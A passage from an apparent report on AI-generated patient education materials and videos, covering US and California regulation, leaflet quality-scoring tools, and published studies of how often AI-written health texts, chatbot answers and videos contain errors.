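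Oversight of speech is also weak. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that the department describes machine translation as text-based. A translator should therefore review the translated script of a dubbed video, but the machine-translation clause does not expressly require anyone to listen to the synthetic voice. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the framework does not clearly include or exclude AI.

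The California and federal rules also require different reviewers. Suppose a model writes to a patient in Los Angeles about her infected wound, a nurse approves the English version, and a translator approves the Spanish version. The hospital has met the federal rule, but the Spanish message arguably needs California's AI notice because no licensed provider has read it. A bilingual doctor who also qualifies as a translator could satisfy both rules.

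### What the quality scores measure

Hospitals and researchers often judge patient education material with standard scoring tools, and the hernia leaflet shows what these can detect.

Readability formulas are the simplest. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade a reader needs, using only the length of sentences and words:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

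Without its title, the leaflet has 40 words, 4 sentences and 48 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.2 − 15.59, or about 2.5. That is far below the sixth-grade level that, according to Li and colleagues, the National Institutes of Health recommends.

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from a US government health research agency, measures whether people can understand material and act on it. In the version for printed material, a rater marks 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability as "agree", "disagree" or, for some items, "not applicable". The score is the share of applicable items marked "agree".

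Seven of the understandability items don't apply because the leaflet is very short and has no pictures or tables. Of the other ten, a rater might agree with seven: the purpose is clear, nothing distracts from it, the language is everyday, the verbs are active, the numbers are clear, the reader has no sums to do and the order is logical. The leaflet fails the other three because it doesn't explain what acetaminophen is, highlight key points or include a helpful picture. Its score is 70%, which researchers often treat as a pass.

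Five of the actionability items apply. The leaflet tells patients what to do, addresses them directly and gives explicit steps, but it has no checklist and no picture of the steps, so it scores 60%. Another rater could reasonably mark an item or two differently.

DISCERN, a British tool for judging written information about treatment choices, has 16 questions, each rated from 1 to 5. Eight cover reliability, including whether the sources and dates are clear and whether the text is balanced. Seven cover treatment, including benefits, risks and alternatives, and the last is an overall rating. The hernia leaflet would score poorly, partly because it was not meant to help patients choose a treatment.

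| Measure | Leaflet with "six tablets" | Leaflet with "twelve tablets" |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| PEMAT understandability | 70% | 70% |
| PEMAT actionability | 60% | 60% |
| DISCERN | Low | Equally low |

"Six" and "twelve" each have one syllable and are equally clear numbers. The hospital could even improve the dangerous version's scores. Adding a chart with a box to tick for each of the twelve tablets would raise its actionability score, even though the dose is wrong. A list of sources, a date and a helpline number could each raise one DISCERN question from 1 to 5, adding 12 points to a total that runs from 16 to 80. The sources wouldn't have to support the dose, or even exist. In one study that Dababneh and colleagues include, ChatGPT invented 37% of its references.

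DISCERN is still useful for finding omissions, because a rater has to look for risks and alternatives. But raters can answer its questions without opening a drug label, and someone has to check the label to find out whether "twelve" is right. This matters when reading research on AI-written material, because Dababneh and colleagues list DISCERN under "accuracy" in their summary of at least two studies.

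### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

If the hospital replaces the leaflet with a chatbot, medical device law may apply. US law defines a medical device partly by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists software for general patient education, including portals that clinicians use to send patients material about an upcoming procedure. Software can tailor this material to the patient and still fall outside the definition.

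FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition, but only if it advises health professionals and lets them check the basis for its advice.

A chatbot that explains what a hernia is would therefore probably count as education. If a patient types that her wound is leaking and the chatbot tells her to wait until Monday, it is probably acting as a device. But software that gathers the same aftercare advice for a nurse to put into discharge papers can fall outside the definition of a device, because the nurse is there to judge the advice.

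FDA doesn't review all software that meets the definition of a device. It lists types of software that may qualify as devices but for which it doesn't enforce the device rules, because they pose less risk.

Companies can try to have their products treated as education by describing them carefully. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and marketed it as not being a diagnostic tool. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that a maker's own description is not enough to avoid regulation, but MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview. A hospital would find it harder to argue that a chatbot is only educational if it gives the chatbot to surgical patients so they can ask about symptoms.

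The government told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, counts one exception in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a product from UpDoc that the agency cleared in December 2025. Innolitics also describes the product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol, which may explain the different count. In March 2026, the FDA gave a patient-facing app from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). That status speeds up review but does not authorise a sale. Hospitals choosing a generative chatbot have therefore had to judge its safety largely for themselves.

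### What the FDA asked in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with 26 questions for the public to answer by October 19. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy.

The FDA suggests rating each function on two scales, as Lenz (2026) describes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first runs from giving neutral information to directing the user towards an action, then acting under supervision, and finally acting alone. The second measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. In the examples Innolitics reports, advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive.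 The FDA would also consider it harmful for a chatbot to send everyone to the emergency department.

Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that software for patients may rank as higher risk than software for clinicians because patients may not recognise a wrong answer. A patient who reads "twelve tablets" in a leaflet may not recognise the error either, but a leaflet is not a device, so none of these proposals would protect that patient.

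For devices, the FDA is considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify. A company would first run its finished product through standard cases, which could cover dosing calculations and communication with people who know little about medicine. It would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example with actors playing patients. Such testing could catch a wrong dose that PEMAT and DISCERN would miss.

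The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because it would save companies money. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade before and may need new legal powers for it. Monitoring can miss problems among discharged patients, because someone who follows bad advice at home may never report it.

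The FDA's discussion paper leaves open the question that matters most for patient education, which is whether a function is a device at all. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't help developers decide this. Formal guidance could take years, as the main guidance documents did after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019.

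### A company's video about obesity

Suppose the maker of the weekly obesity injection pays for a two-minute video in which an avatar talks about obesity without mentioning any drug. Like the company's web page about obesity, the video falls outside the FDA's promotion rules only if it doesn't hint at a drug either. According to Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2025* (2025), the agency also expects such material to look different from the company's branded advertising and to appear separately from it.

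A company that generates both advertisements and patient education could easily blur them by accident. If an educational video reuses the avatar, colours and kitchen setting from the company's advertisement for an injectable drug, it may suggest the drug without naming it. Fair-balance rules would then apply to the video, which contains no risk information.

Even if the company avoids this mistake, the video can still be one-sided. It could describe the dangers of obesity at length and urge viewers to "ask about medical treatment" without mentioning diet or surgery. The FTC could act if the video were deceptive, but no US rule requires the video to cover the alternatives. In the United Kingdom, the company's signatory would have to certify the video even if it counted as education.

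The answer may change if the company gives a hospital a grant and the hospital makes the video. Chambers describes FDA guidance under which the agency does not regulate industry-supported educational activities that are independent of the company's influence and control. The guidance mainly concerns scientific education, so it applies to a patient video only by analogy. For an AI-generated video, the test of independence should probably include who wrote the prompts, chose the source documents, and approved the script.

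### A hospital leaflet from a sponsor's tool

Now suppose the same company gives the hospital a free AI tool for writing leaflets, and a nurse uses it to draft one about treating obesity. FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software does not settle this case, because it expressly leaves out the labelling rules for such software when a drug company distributes it.

Whether the leaflet counts as the hospital's or the company's probably depends on who controls the content. If the company supplies only a general writing program and the hospital chooses the sources, the leaflet is the hospital's own. If the company loads the tool with its approved claims about the injection and the hospital prints the output, the leaflet is in effect a company brochure. Chambers notes that courts have read "labelling" broadly enough to include most promotional material, so the company should put the tool's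 output through medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review and include the risks. Offering the tool free to encourage prescriptions could also violate the Anti-Kickback Statute.

The hardest case lies between these two. Suppose the tool can draw on published research, but the drug company has loaded only its own trials. The leaflet describes the injection and its risks correctly but omits a rival drug and surgery. A doctor checks every sentence and approves the leaflet. In California, that review would also remove the need for an AI notice. Patients would see no sign that the company had chosen the evidence.

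The doctor could not tell this from the leaflet alone. The hospital would have to ask the company what the tool contains, or give the same request to a tool with no tie to a drug company and compare the treatments each draft mentions.

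## How often AI-written health materials are wrong

A hospital whose nurses draft leaflets with a language model needs to know how many leaflets will contain a mistake and how many of the mistakes could hurt someone. Dozens of studies have examined such material, but few give a figure that a hospital could use. Some count wrong claims, some count faulty answers, and many report experts' scores out of five.

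### What an error rate counts

Suppose a model gets 0.5% of its claims wrong, and the errors are independent. A leaflet with 40 claims then has about an 82% chance (0.995^40) of being entirely correct, so about 18% of such leaflets would contain at least one error.

| Share of claims that are wrong | 10-claim leaflets with an error | 40-claim leaflets with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
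| 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 3.2% | 28% | 73% |

To keep 99% of 40-claim leaflets free of errors, a model could get only about one claim in 4,000 wrong.

Real errors are not fully independent. A model using an outdated guideline may make six mistakes in one leaflet and none in the next ten. Fewer leaflets would then contain an error than the table indicates, but those that did would have more errors on average.

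The 3.2% in the last row is a measured rate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used software to screen AI-written claims about the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines, then had experts check 100 of the claims the software had accepted. Five were wrong, including three of the 11 that a second AI judge had disputed. The study therefore weighted the sample to match the full set of claims, which gave an error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Across that interval, between 25% and 94% of 40-claim leaflets would contain at least one error, though this is only an illustration because guideline questions are more technical than most leaflets.

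Two answers gave the threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats a minute when the guideline gives 170, one left 130 out of a blood pressure target, and another overstated a recommendation as belonging to the strongest class. None of the five errors was a fabrication. A patient might never notice a threshold that is off by five beats, while "twelve tablets" in the hernia leaflet could destroy the liver, but each counts as one error. Measuring the rate of harmful errors requires separately judging what would happen if the patient believed the text.

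Other researchers score each answer as a whole. The main measure in *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of models on pancreatic cancer, is the share of answers with at least one factual error. A longer answer has more chances to contain an error, so a model can improve its score by writing less.

All of these figures depend on someone noticing the error. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes a recheck of chatbot answers on pregnancy and young adults' mental health that reviewers had already checked for mistakes. The researchers selected sections where a language model disagreed with the original reviewer. When the model flagged an error in a section that the reviewer had passed, medical experts agreed with the model 78% of the time. Because the sections were chosen for disagreement, this figure is not the share of all errors that reviewers missed, but it does suggest that error rates based on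 one reader per answer are too low.

### How experts rate generated leaflets

The November 2026 review by Li and colleagues covers 30 studies of new leaflets but gives no overall error rate. The studies' methods differed so much that the reviewers mapped the ratings instead of pooling them. They also did not grade the quality of the studies. Most of the 22 sets of leaflets scored with DISCERN were rated good or better. On PEMAT, most leaflets scored well for understandability but poorly for actionability. No study reported using patients as raters. The studies that gave dates collected their texts between October 2023 and May 2025, so the ratings apply to models that companies have since replaced.

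Leaflets can score well on DISCERN despite poor accuracy. Li and colleagues' review lists ChatGPT's leaflets on eight common drugs as "excellent" on DISCERN, but the researchers who compared them with leaflets from Lexicomp, a professional drug reference, advised against using ChatGPT for medication education. The only other set of drug leaflets in the review with a DISCERN rating was also rated "excellent". ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini wrote that set in June 2024. It covered semaglutide, tirzepatide and liraglutide, which belong to the family of drugs that includes the best-known obesity injections.

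*Evaluating the quality of large language model-generated preoperative patient education material* (2025) tested six models on July 18, 2025, by having each write one leaflet for each of six operations, from appendix removal to heart bypass. Three surgeons or other specialists in the relevant field judged each leaflet against clinical guidelines. Average accuracy ranged from 3.5 out of 5 for DeepSeek-R1 to 4.0 for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which the researchers called excellent. However, a 5 meant "fully consistent and clinically accurate", and none of the 36 leaflets got a 5, so by a strict count the specialists judged none of them fully accurate. The published scores don't show whether a typical 4 reflected a clumsy phrase or a wrong instruction about when to stop eating before surgery.

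*Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions* (Cohen, Tailor and colleagues, 2026) reported higher ratings from retina specialists. The January 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Microsoft Copilot wrote two paragraphs on each of ten uncommon eye conditions, and three surgeons gave them average accuracy scores of 4.70, 4.85 and 4.30 out of 5. The surgeons complained most often about missing material on gene therapy, prognosis and long-term monitoring, and about unexplained technical terms. The researchers did not count potentially unsafe statements separately. Two paragraphs also contain far fewer claims than a full guide to preparing for surgery, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

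*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries read by clinicians rather than patients. Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised the symptoms, medicines and mood that cancer patients had logged in an app, and 19 staff at a London hospital trust compared the summaries with the records. None of them gave a rating below 3 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness or the other listed qualities. But in written comments they noted omissions, outdated information and problems with doses, and the separate score for overall quality fell to 2 where doses were the complaint. The cause was that the model had never received the medication data the clinicians expected to see. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues work for the company that makes the app, and they report having fixed the problems before a second test.

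### Generated text against human-written text

A hospital can't judge a model's error rate without knowing how often its existing human-written leaflets are wrong. If two in ten of those contain errors, a model that makes errors in one in ten would be an improvement.

The most careful comparison concerns childhood asthma. In *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 243 health professionals and 276 relatives of children with asthma in Shanghai to read answers from an expert-written Chinese guide, answers GPT-4o wrote in August 2024, or simplified versions of the GPT-4o answers. The readers did not know which they had. On a scale from 19 to 95, professionals gave the expert text an average of 73.0 and the GPT-4o text 76.2, while relatives gave them 64.2 and 68.8. None of the differences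 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is good evidence that readers find generated text as credible and useful as expert text, but the scale measured readers' opinions of the text, not its accuracy. A lung specialist had already removed 13 problematic items from the 100 generated, so readers never saw the worst of GPT-4o's output. They also could not have recognized generated text by its style, since only 7.3% of those who read it identified it as AI-generated.

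Newer models did better on accuracy in a study of guides for families of babies who go home on oxygen. *Evaluation of large language models in generating and optimizing educational materials* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in November 2025, including ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by having them write guides in Chinese for parents and grandparents. Two senior neonatal nurses scored the guides without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (errors that endanger life), every model had a median score of 1. The median was 2 for 20 articles that hospitals, doctors and health media had published on WeChat, a Chinese social media platform.

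That result favours the models, with two reservations. The articles came from the top of a search page, so they may be worse than the leaflets a good hospital hands out. The reported median and quartiles also may not reflect rare but serious errors. Each model wrote 20 guides for each kind of request, and four of those 20 could contain a life-threatening error without changing the median or quartiles.

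When Liu and colleagues asked the models to rewrite the WeChat articles in plainer words, the new versions were easier to understand but not measurably more accurate than the originals. A hospital that uses a model to simplify its old leaflets shouldn't assume that the model will also correct their errors.

Two comparisons with leaflets from ENT UK, the British ear, nose and throat surgeons' body, suggest that AI-written patient materials have improved in quality. In a 2024 study that Dababneh and colleagues review, ENT UK's leaflets were higher in quality and easier to read than GPT-3.5's text. By May 2025, according to Li and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched ENT UK's leaflets for quality, though their text was still harder to read. The two studies used different topics and raters, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

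### Reading level

A correct leaflet doesn't help a patient who can't read it. For each subject, Li and colleagues recorded the lowest school grade that any readability formula gave to any model's text. Even by this favourable measure, only 3 of 37 sets of leaflets met the recommended sixth-grade level. By the highest grade, 25 of the 37 needed a college education or more.

Much of the reading difficulty comes from what people ask for. In Cohen and colleagues' study, leaflets on eye conditions were written at about grade 15, the level of a third-year university student, when the request did not mention reading level. When the researchers asked for a seventh-grade level, Gemini wrote at grade 7.9, ChatGPT at 10.3 and Copilot at 10.8. Models also differ when the request is the same. Six models that wrote leaflets for surgical patients all had instructions to avoid complex medical terms, but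 Grok 4 wrote at grades 6.3 to 7.4 and Claude Opus 4 at grades 11.6 to 18.9.

Professional societies also often miss the sixth-grade reading target. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Versus Professional Society Patient Education Materials* compares ChatGPT's text with the societies' own on 25 topics in each of four specialties. Its DISCERN scores are out of 80.

| Specialty | Society's grade | ChatGPT's grade | Society's DISCERN | ChatGPT's DISCERN |
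|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterology | 8.7 | 10.4 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| Surgery | 9.8 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Anaesthesiology | 10.2 | 8.0 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Ophthalmology | 8.4 | 6.4 | 69.2 | 65.6 |

ChatGPT's text was easier to read in three of the four comparisons. It scored clearly higher on quality in surgery and a few points lower in ophthalmology. Readability is still a problem with newer models, however. The full title of *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* (2026), on a model that OpenAI released in March 2026, includes the phrase "persistent readability challenges".

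Asking a model for plain language can remove useful content. When Liu and colleagues told six models to use everyday words and short sentences and to keep the reading difficulty as low as possible, DISCERN scores fell for all six. Qwen-3-Max's median dropped from 57 to 40.5. The texts did not become significantly easier to understand, perhaps because the ordinary versions already scored above 90% on that measure. In Xu and colleagues' study, simplified asthma text had shorter sentences and fewer difficult words, but readers rated it no higher than the expert text. Most of those readers had university degrees, so they may not have needed the simpler version.

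Cohen and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy at the lower reading level, but the surgeons most often objected that the simpler leaflets left out long-term monitoring. A hospital that asks for sixth-grade text should therefore check it against the longer version as well as running it through a readability formula.

### Answers from chatbots

Error rates are usually higher for chatbot answers than for leaflets, but the tasks differ. A hospital gives its hernia leaflet only to people who have had a hernia operation. A chatbot may be asked "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" without being told whether the baby is two weeks or eleven months old, and the right answer depends on the age.

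The main study is Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. Between September and December 2024, the researchers put 222 questions about adult medicine, children's health and women's health to the free public versions of four chatbots. They typed each question without added instructions, as a patient might. Physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified physician would have written, and "unsafe" if acting on it could harm the patient.

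Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest problematic answers (21.6%), followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama 3 (43.2%). The share of answers that were unsafe was 5.0% for Claude, 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o. The most common fault was answering without first asking for essential information about the patient. Between 18% and 22% of each chatbot's answers lacked an important fact or piece of advice.

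Some of the errors were falsehoods that would be just as dangerous in a leaflet. Several chatbots recommended giving water to young infants, which can kill them. Gemini said a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast. Llama suggested using tweezers to remove modelling clay from a child's ear.

The study has three limits. Only one physician judged the answers to each question, and a second might have disagreed. The researchers also chose questions that ask for advice about diagnosis or treatment because these carry the most risk. This weakens their estimate that chatbots could give more than 2 million unsafe answers a month in the United States, because they applied the 5% rate to the 43 million people who ask medical questions monthly, many of whom presumably ask safer questions. No doctors answered the 222 questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues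 expect that doctors would give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, which is plausible because doctors know the patient and can see the medical record, but the claim hasn't been tested.

A smaller study of celiac disease, *Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education* (Bertin, Branchi and colleagues, 2025), reports "misinformation rates" of 13.3% for Gemini 2.0, 23.3% for ChatGPT-4 and 24.2% for Claude 3.7, from answers collected between January and April 2025. These rates can be easy to misquote because they are percentages of specialists' readings, not of answers. Each model answered 20 questions, and six specialists read every answer, which makes 120 readings per model. For ChatGPT-4, the specialists marked misinformation in 28 of the 120 readings.

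Those 28 marks could fall on as few as five of the 20 answers, if the specialists mostly agreed, or on all 20. The specialists hardly agreed, scoring 0.05 for ChatGPT-4, 0.10 for Claude and 0.19 for Gemini on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If their marks had been wholly unrelated, about 80% of ChatGPT-4's answers would have received at least one. That would not mean 80% of the answers were false, since a specialist who is alone in objecting may be mistaken. The claim that "23% of answers contained misinformation" is no better supported.

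Even a single paper can be inconsistent about what a percentage counts. Bertin and colleagues cite earlier research on discharge summaries that a model had rewritten for patients. They say in one place that 18% of summaries raised safety concerns, and in another that 18% of reviews did. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* (2026) gives what appears to be the same result as 18% of "responses", including 6% with invented information.

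The celiac answers were weakest on practical matters. Answers to "What is celiac disease?" scored between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, but answers to a question about keeping gluten out of a shared kitchen scored between 3.0 and 3.3. Claude suggested colour-coding utensils without properly explaining why a patient needs separate ones.

Cohen and colleagues tested the same three models on answering questions and producing leaflets. Answers to 50 common questions about eye conditions averaged 3.81 to 4.16 for accuracy, compared with 4.30 to 4.85 for the leaflets. A different panel of surgeons scored each set, so some of the gap may be due to stricter scoring of the answers.

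The most accurate answers can also be the least complete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports that Copilot and Gemini were highly accurate, but that a typical answer contained only 61% of the relevant information for Copilot and 74% for Gemini. Both chatbots were least complete on the question about precautions to take with the drug, and they were most accurate on that question partly because they left out so many precautions.

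### What newer models have changed

Many of the most alarming figures describe models that few people use now. In the studies collected in *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, ChatGPT answered only half of the drug questions correctly when researchers compared it with a hospital-style drug information service, and GPT-4 got about 84% of dose recommendations right. These figures, and the exact percentages in Draelos and colleagues' study of 2024 chatbots, are useful as history, but a company or hospital choosing a tool in late 2026 should not treat them as current.

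*Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* compared ChatGPT-4o's answers to 61 questions in 2024 with ChatGPT-5.6 Luna's answers to the same questions in 2026. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 (86.9%) to 57 (93.4%). Of the eight faulty answers, four became fully accurate, three improved but were still misleading, and one was still misleading with no reported improvement. No accurate answer got worse.

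The share of faulty answers halved, but with so few questions the result is not statistically significant. If improvement and decline were equally likely, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight. The improvement is probably real, because it matches Liu and colleagues' finding that late-2025 models wrote accurate guides to home oxygen. About one answer in 15 was still misleading, even though the questions were about a cancer with well-established treatment.

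AI models do less well on harder medical work. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1, on 941 tasks from the records of 405 people with a cancer of the upper throat. The models had to make clinicians' decisions, such as choosing which scan to order or staging the cancer (classifying how far it had spread), so the results don't carry over directly to patient leaflets. GPT-5.1 scored 94.7 out of 100 for its decisions at diagnosis but 54.2 for staging. Gemini 3.1 had the best staging score, at 56.0.

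Average scores for following safety requirements looked high, from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100. Yet the typical model broke at least one safety requirement in 87.7% of cases at the staging step, 37.6% at treatment and 16.1% at follow-up. Both sets of numbers can be right because each case had four or five safety requirements on average, and breaking one was enough to count as a failure. The 30 models included small ones that no hospital would pick for this work, so the best models would do better than the typical figures.

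Several newer models can write at close to a sixth or seventh grade level when asked, so the old objection that models can't write for ordinary readers no longer holds. Their tendency to answer too soon may be more persistent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a focused task with a broad, open question, all 30 models made worse decisions. Patients mostly ask broad questions, and a nurse who types "write a leaflet about hernia surgery" is also making a broad request.

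### Why the studies disagree

Readers of these studies could conclude that AI-generated material is nearly perfect or that it is unfit for use. Part of the disagreement comes from five-point scales. Suppose one model writes 100 leaflets, of which 80 score 5 and 20 score 4 because of trivial errors. A second model also writes 100, of which 95 score 5 and five score 1 because of errors that could kill someone. Both models average 4.8. A study that reported only the average would rate them equal, and a hospital relying on that study might choose the second model.

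Ratings also vary with the rater's profession. On the five questions about diet in the celiac study, the stomach and bowel specialists gave the models average accuracy scores of 4.2 to 4.6, while the dietitians gave them 3.1 to 3.5. Dietitians regularly explain how to shop and cook without gluten, so they may have noticed gaps that the doctors missed. A hospital that asks only surgeons to check a leaflet on recovery at home could also miss gaps, since nurses and physiotherapists know more about what goes wrong there.

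The wording of the prompt matters more than many studies allow for. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detailed checklist improved the models' decisions but made them more likely to add claims that the patient's record did not support and to break safety requirements. The same prompt can also produce a different leaflet each time, yet some of the studies in Li and colleagues' review ran their prompt only once per model.

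Many studies also have nothing to compare the model with. Dababneh and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of AI in informed consent, 28 of them cross-sectional. They rated only two of those 28 as good, and the lack of a comparison group was one of the most common weaknesses. Reading grade was the only outcome that enough studies had reported in a form the reviewers could combine. They abandoned a pooled figure because 98% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

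The last difficulty is sample size, which is also the one a hospital can do most about. If experts check 20 leaflets and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 leaflets without a serious error, it could still be 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such leaflets. Few published studies check close to 300 leaflets for one model and one kind of request. A large hospital could reach that number in a year or two by recording what its reviewers correct in each draft and how serious each error was.

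## How often AI-generated health videos are wrong

Researchers have tested far fewer AI-generated videos than AI-written texts. Li and colleagues drew on 30 studies just of new leaflets, while Ma and colleagues searched for studies of every kind of AI-generated health video up to February 2026 and found ten. The three tests that come closest to measuring accuracy in videos for patients or the public covered 36 videos in total, and their main scores don't show how many contained a dangerous mistake. A hospital can use this research to learn where videos tend to go wrong, but can't use it to estimate how often its own videos will be wrong.

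### Three ways to make a video

Suppose a hospital wants a one-minute video showing patients how to give themselves a weekly obesity injection. A nurse has already checked the script, which tells patients to inject into the abdomen.

In an assembled video, software lays stock clips or AI-generated still images over a narrated script. If the stock library has no clip of this injection, the software may use one of a nurse vaccinating someone in the arm. The footage is real and the narration is correct, but patients see the wrong injection site.

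A text-to-video model generates every frame of a scene, so the action itself can be wrong. For example, a woman using an injector may press it against her skin with the cap still on, or lift it away before the dose has gone in.

In an avatar video, the presenter reads the approved script, so the video is about as accurate as the script. Errors are more likely if the avatar also answers questions, because the software may play the wrong answer, or a language model may write a new one that nobody has checked.

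Many products mix these methods. If a model wrote the script, the video can also contain any of the errors found in AI-written leaflets.

### Accurate words over inaccurate pictures

The clearest evidence on assembled videos comes from eye surgery. *Assessing the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Han, Jaafar and colleagues, 2024) tested three tools, InVideo, EasyVid and ClipTalk, by asking each for a patient's guide to each of three laser operations that correct eyesight. The prompt told the tools to be "as anatomically and surgically accurate as possible". Three of the researchers, all experienced in this surgery, graded the nine videos from 0 to 3 and compared them with professional videos from the American Academy of Ophthalmology and the equipment maker Zeiss.

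Graders scored the medical accuracy of the pictures from 0 (right at no step of the operation) to 3 (right at every step). The professional videos all scored 3. The AI-generated videos averaged between 0 and 1, and four of the nine got a 0 from every grader.

InVideo used stock footage, including routine eye examinations and what looked like random clips from other kinds of surgery. EasyVid and ClipTalk showed slideshows of AI-generated stills. These were about eye surgery, but they contained invented details, such as a laser beam coming out of the overhead operating light.

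The researchers then tried to correct InVideo's work. When they gave it an article about the operation, it added accurate details to the script, such as the antibiotic drops that patients receive. But it replied that it could not remove the irrelevant clips, so reviewers would have had to replace those themselves.

Han and colleagues' conclusion that the narration was accurate is a little generous. Eight of the nine scripts did not differ significantly from the professional ones, but the ninth, from ClipTalk, averaged 0.67 out of 3, and all three tools made some script errors. The researchers calculated that the study had a statistical power of 47%, well below the usual target of 80%, so it could easily have missed real differences. The total scores also suggest problems beyond the pictures. On the three other measures combined (script accuracy, sharpness, and how well words and pictures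 matched), the AI-generated videos scored between 5.0 and 7.3 out of 9, while the professional videos scored 9.

The scores for pictures are so low that these doubts hardly matter, though the tools date from 2024. Still images from that period had the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* describes a test in which reviewers judged 80.8% of heart diagrams from the image model DALL-E 3 anatomically incorrect or fabricated. Newer image models probably do better.

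A wrong picture matters more when the patient will act on it. Someone who thinks the laser is in the ceiling lamp is misinformed, but a surgeon will still operate the laser. A patient who learns to inject from a video will copy the hands on the screen, including any mistakes.

### What "2 out of 5" is based on

According to the summary of Ma and colleagues' review, AI-generated health videos "consistently received low scores" on standard scales, with most getting 2 out of 5 on the Global Quality Scale, which rates a video's overall flow and usefulness. But only two of the ten studies in the review used that scale, and their results were opposite.

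In a 2025 study, Shahrul and Syed Mohamed used five AI tools to make seven videos about brushing and diet for people with braces, and judged the videos' quality and relevance poor. Their prompt told the tools to rely on material from nine organisations, including the British Orthodontic Society and Public Health England. Naming good sources was evidently not enough, perhaps because some of the tools never opened them.

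The other study, *Artificial intelligence vs. human evaluation of anesthesia education videos* (Taskin and Yilmaz Ak, 2026), compared 20 AI-generated videos from YouTube with 20 made by human educators. Two anaesthesiologists gave the AI-generated videos an average of 4.45 out of 5 for overall quality and the human-made ones 4.62, a difference that could be due to chance. The "2 out of 5" in the review therefore seems to describe the seven videos about braces.

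However, the higher scores are not a better guide to patient videos. Taskin and Yilmaz Ak counted a video as AI-generated if its maker disclosed using AI for the script, narration, presenter or editing, so some of the 20 may have been mostly ordinary footage. Also, many anaesthesia videos are meant for trainees. A video could still rate highly for flow and usefulness even if one picture were dangerously wrong. On DISCERN, which puts more weight on reliability and sources, the AI-generated videos scored significantly lower than the others, with 62.8 out of 80 against 68.5.

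Other gaps in the ten studies make them hard to build on. Six used no scoring tool to judge the quality or content of their videos. Five did not specify their prompts, so nobody can repeat those tests on a newer model to see whether it does better.

### Scenes made by a text-to-video model

Ma and colleagues include one small study of scenes made entirely by an AI model. Nursing researchers generated five clips with OpenAI's Sora and reported inaccuracies and departures from clinical standards that could put patients at risk.

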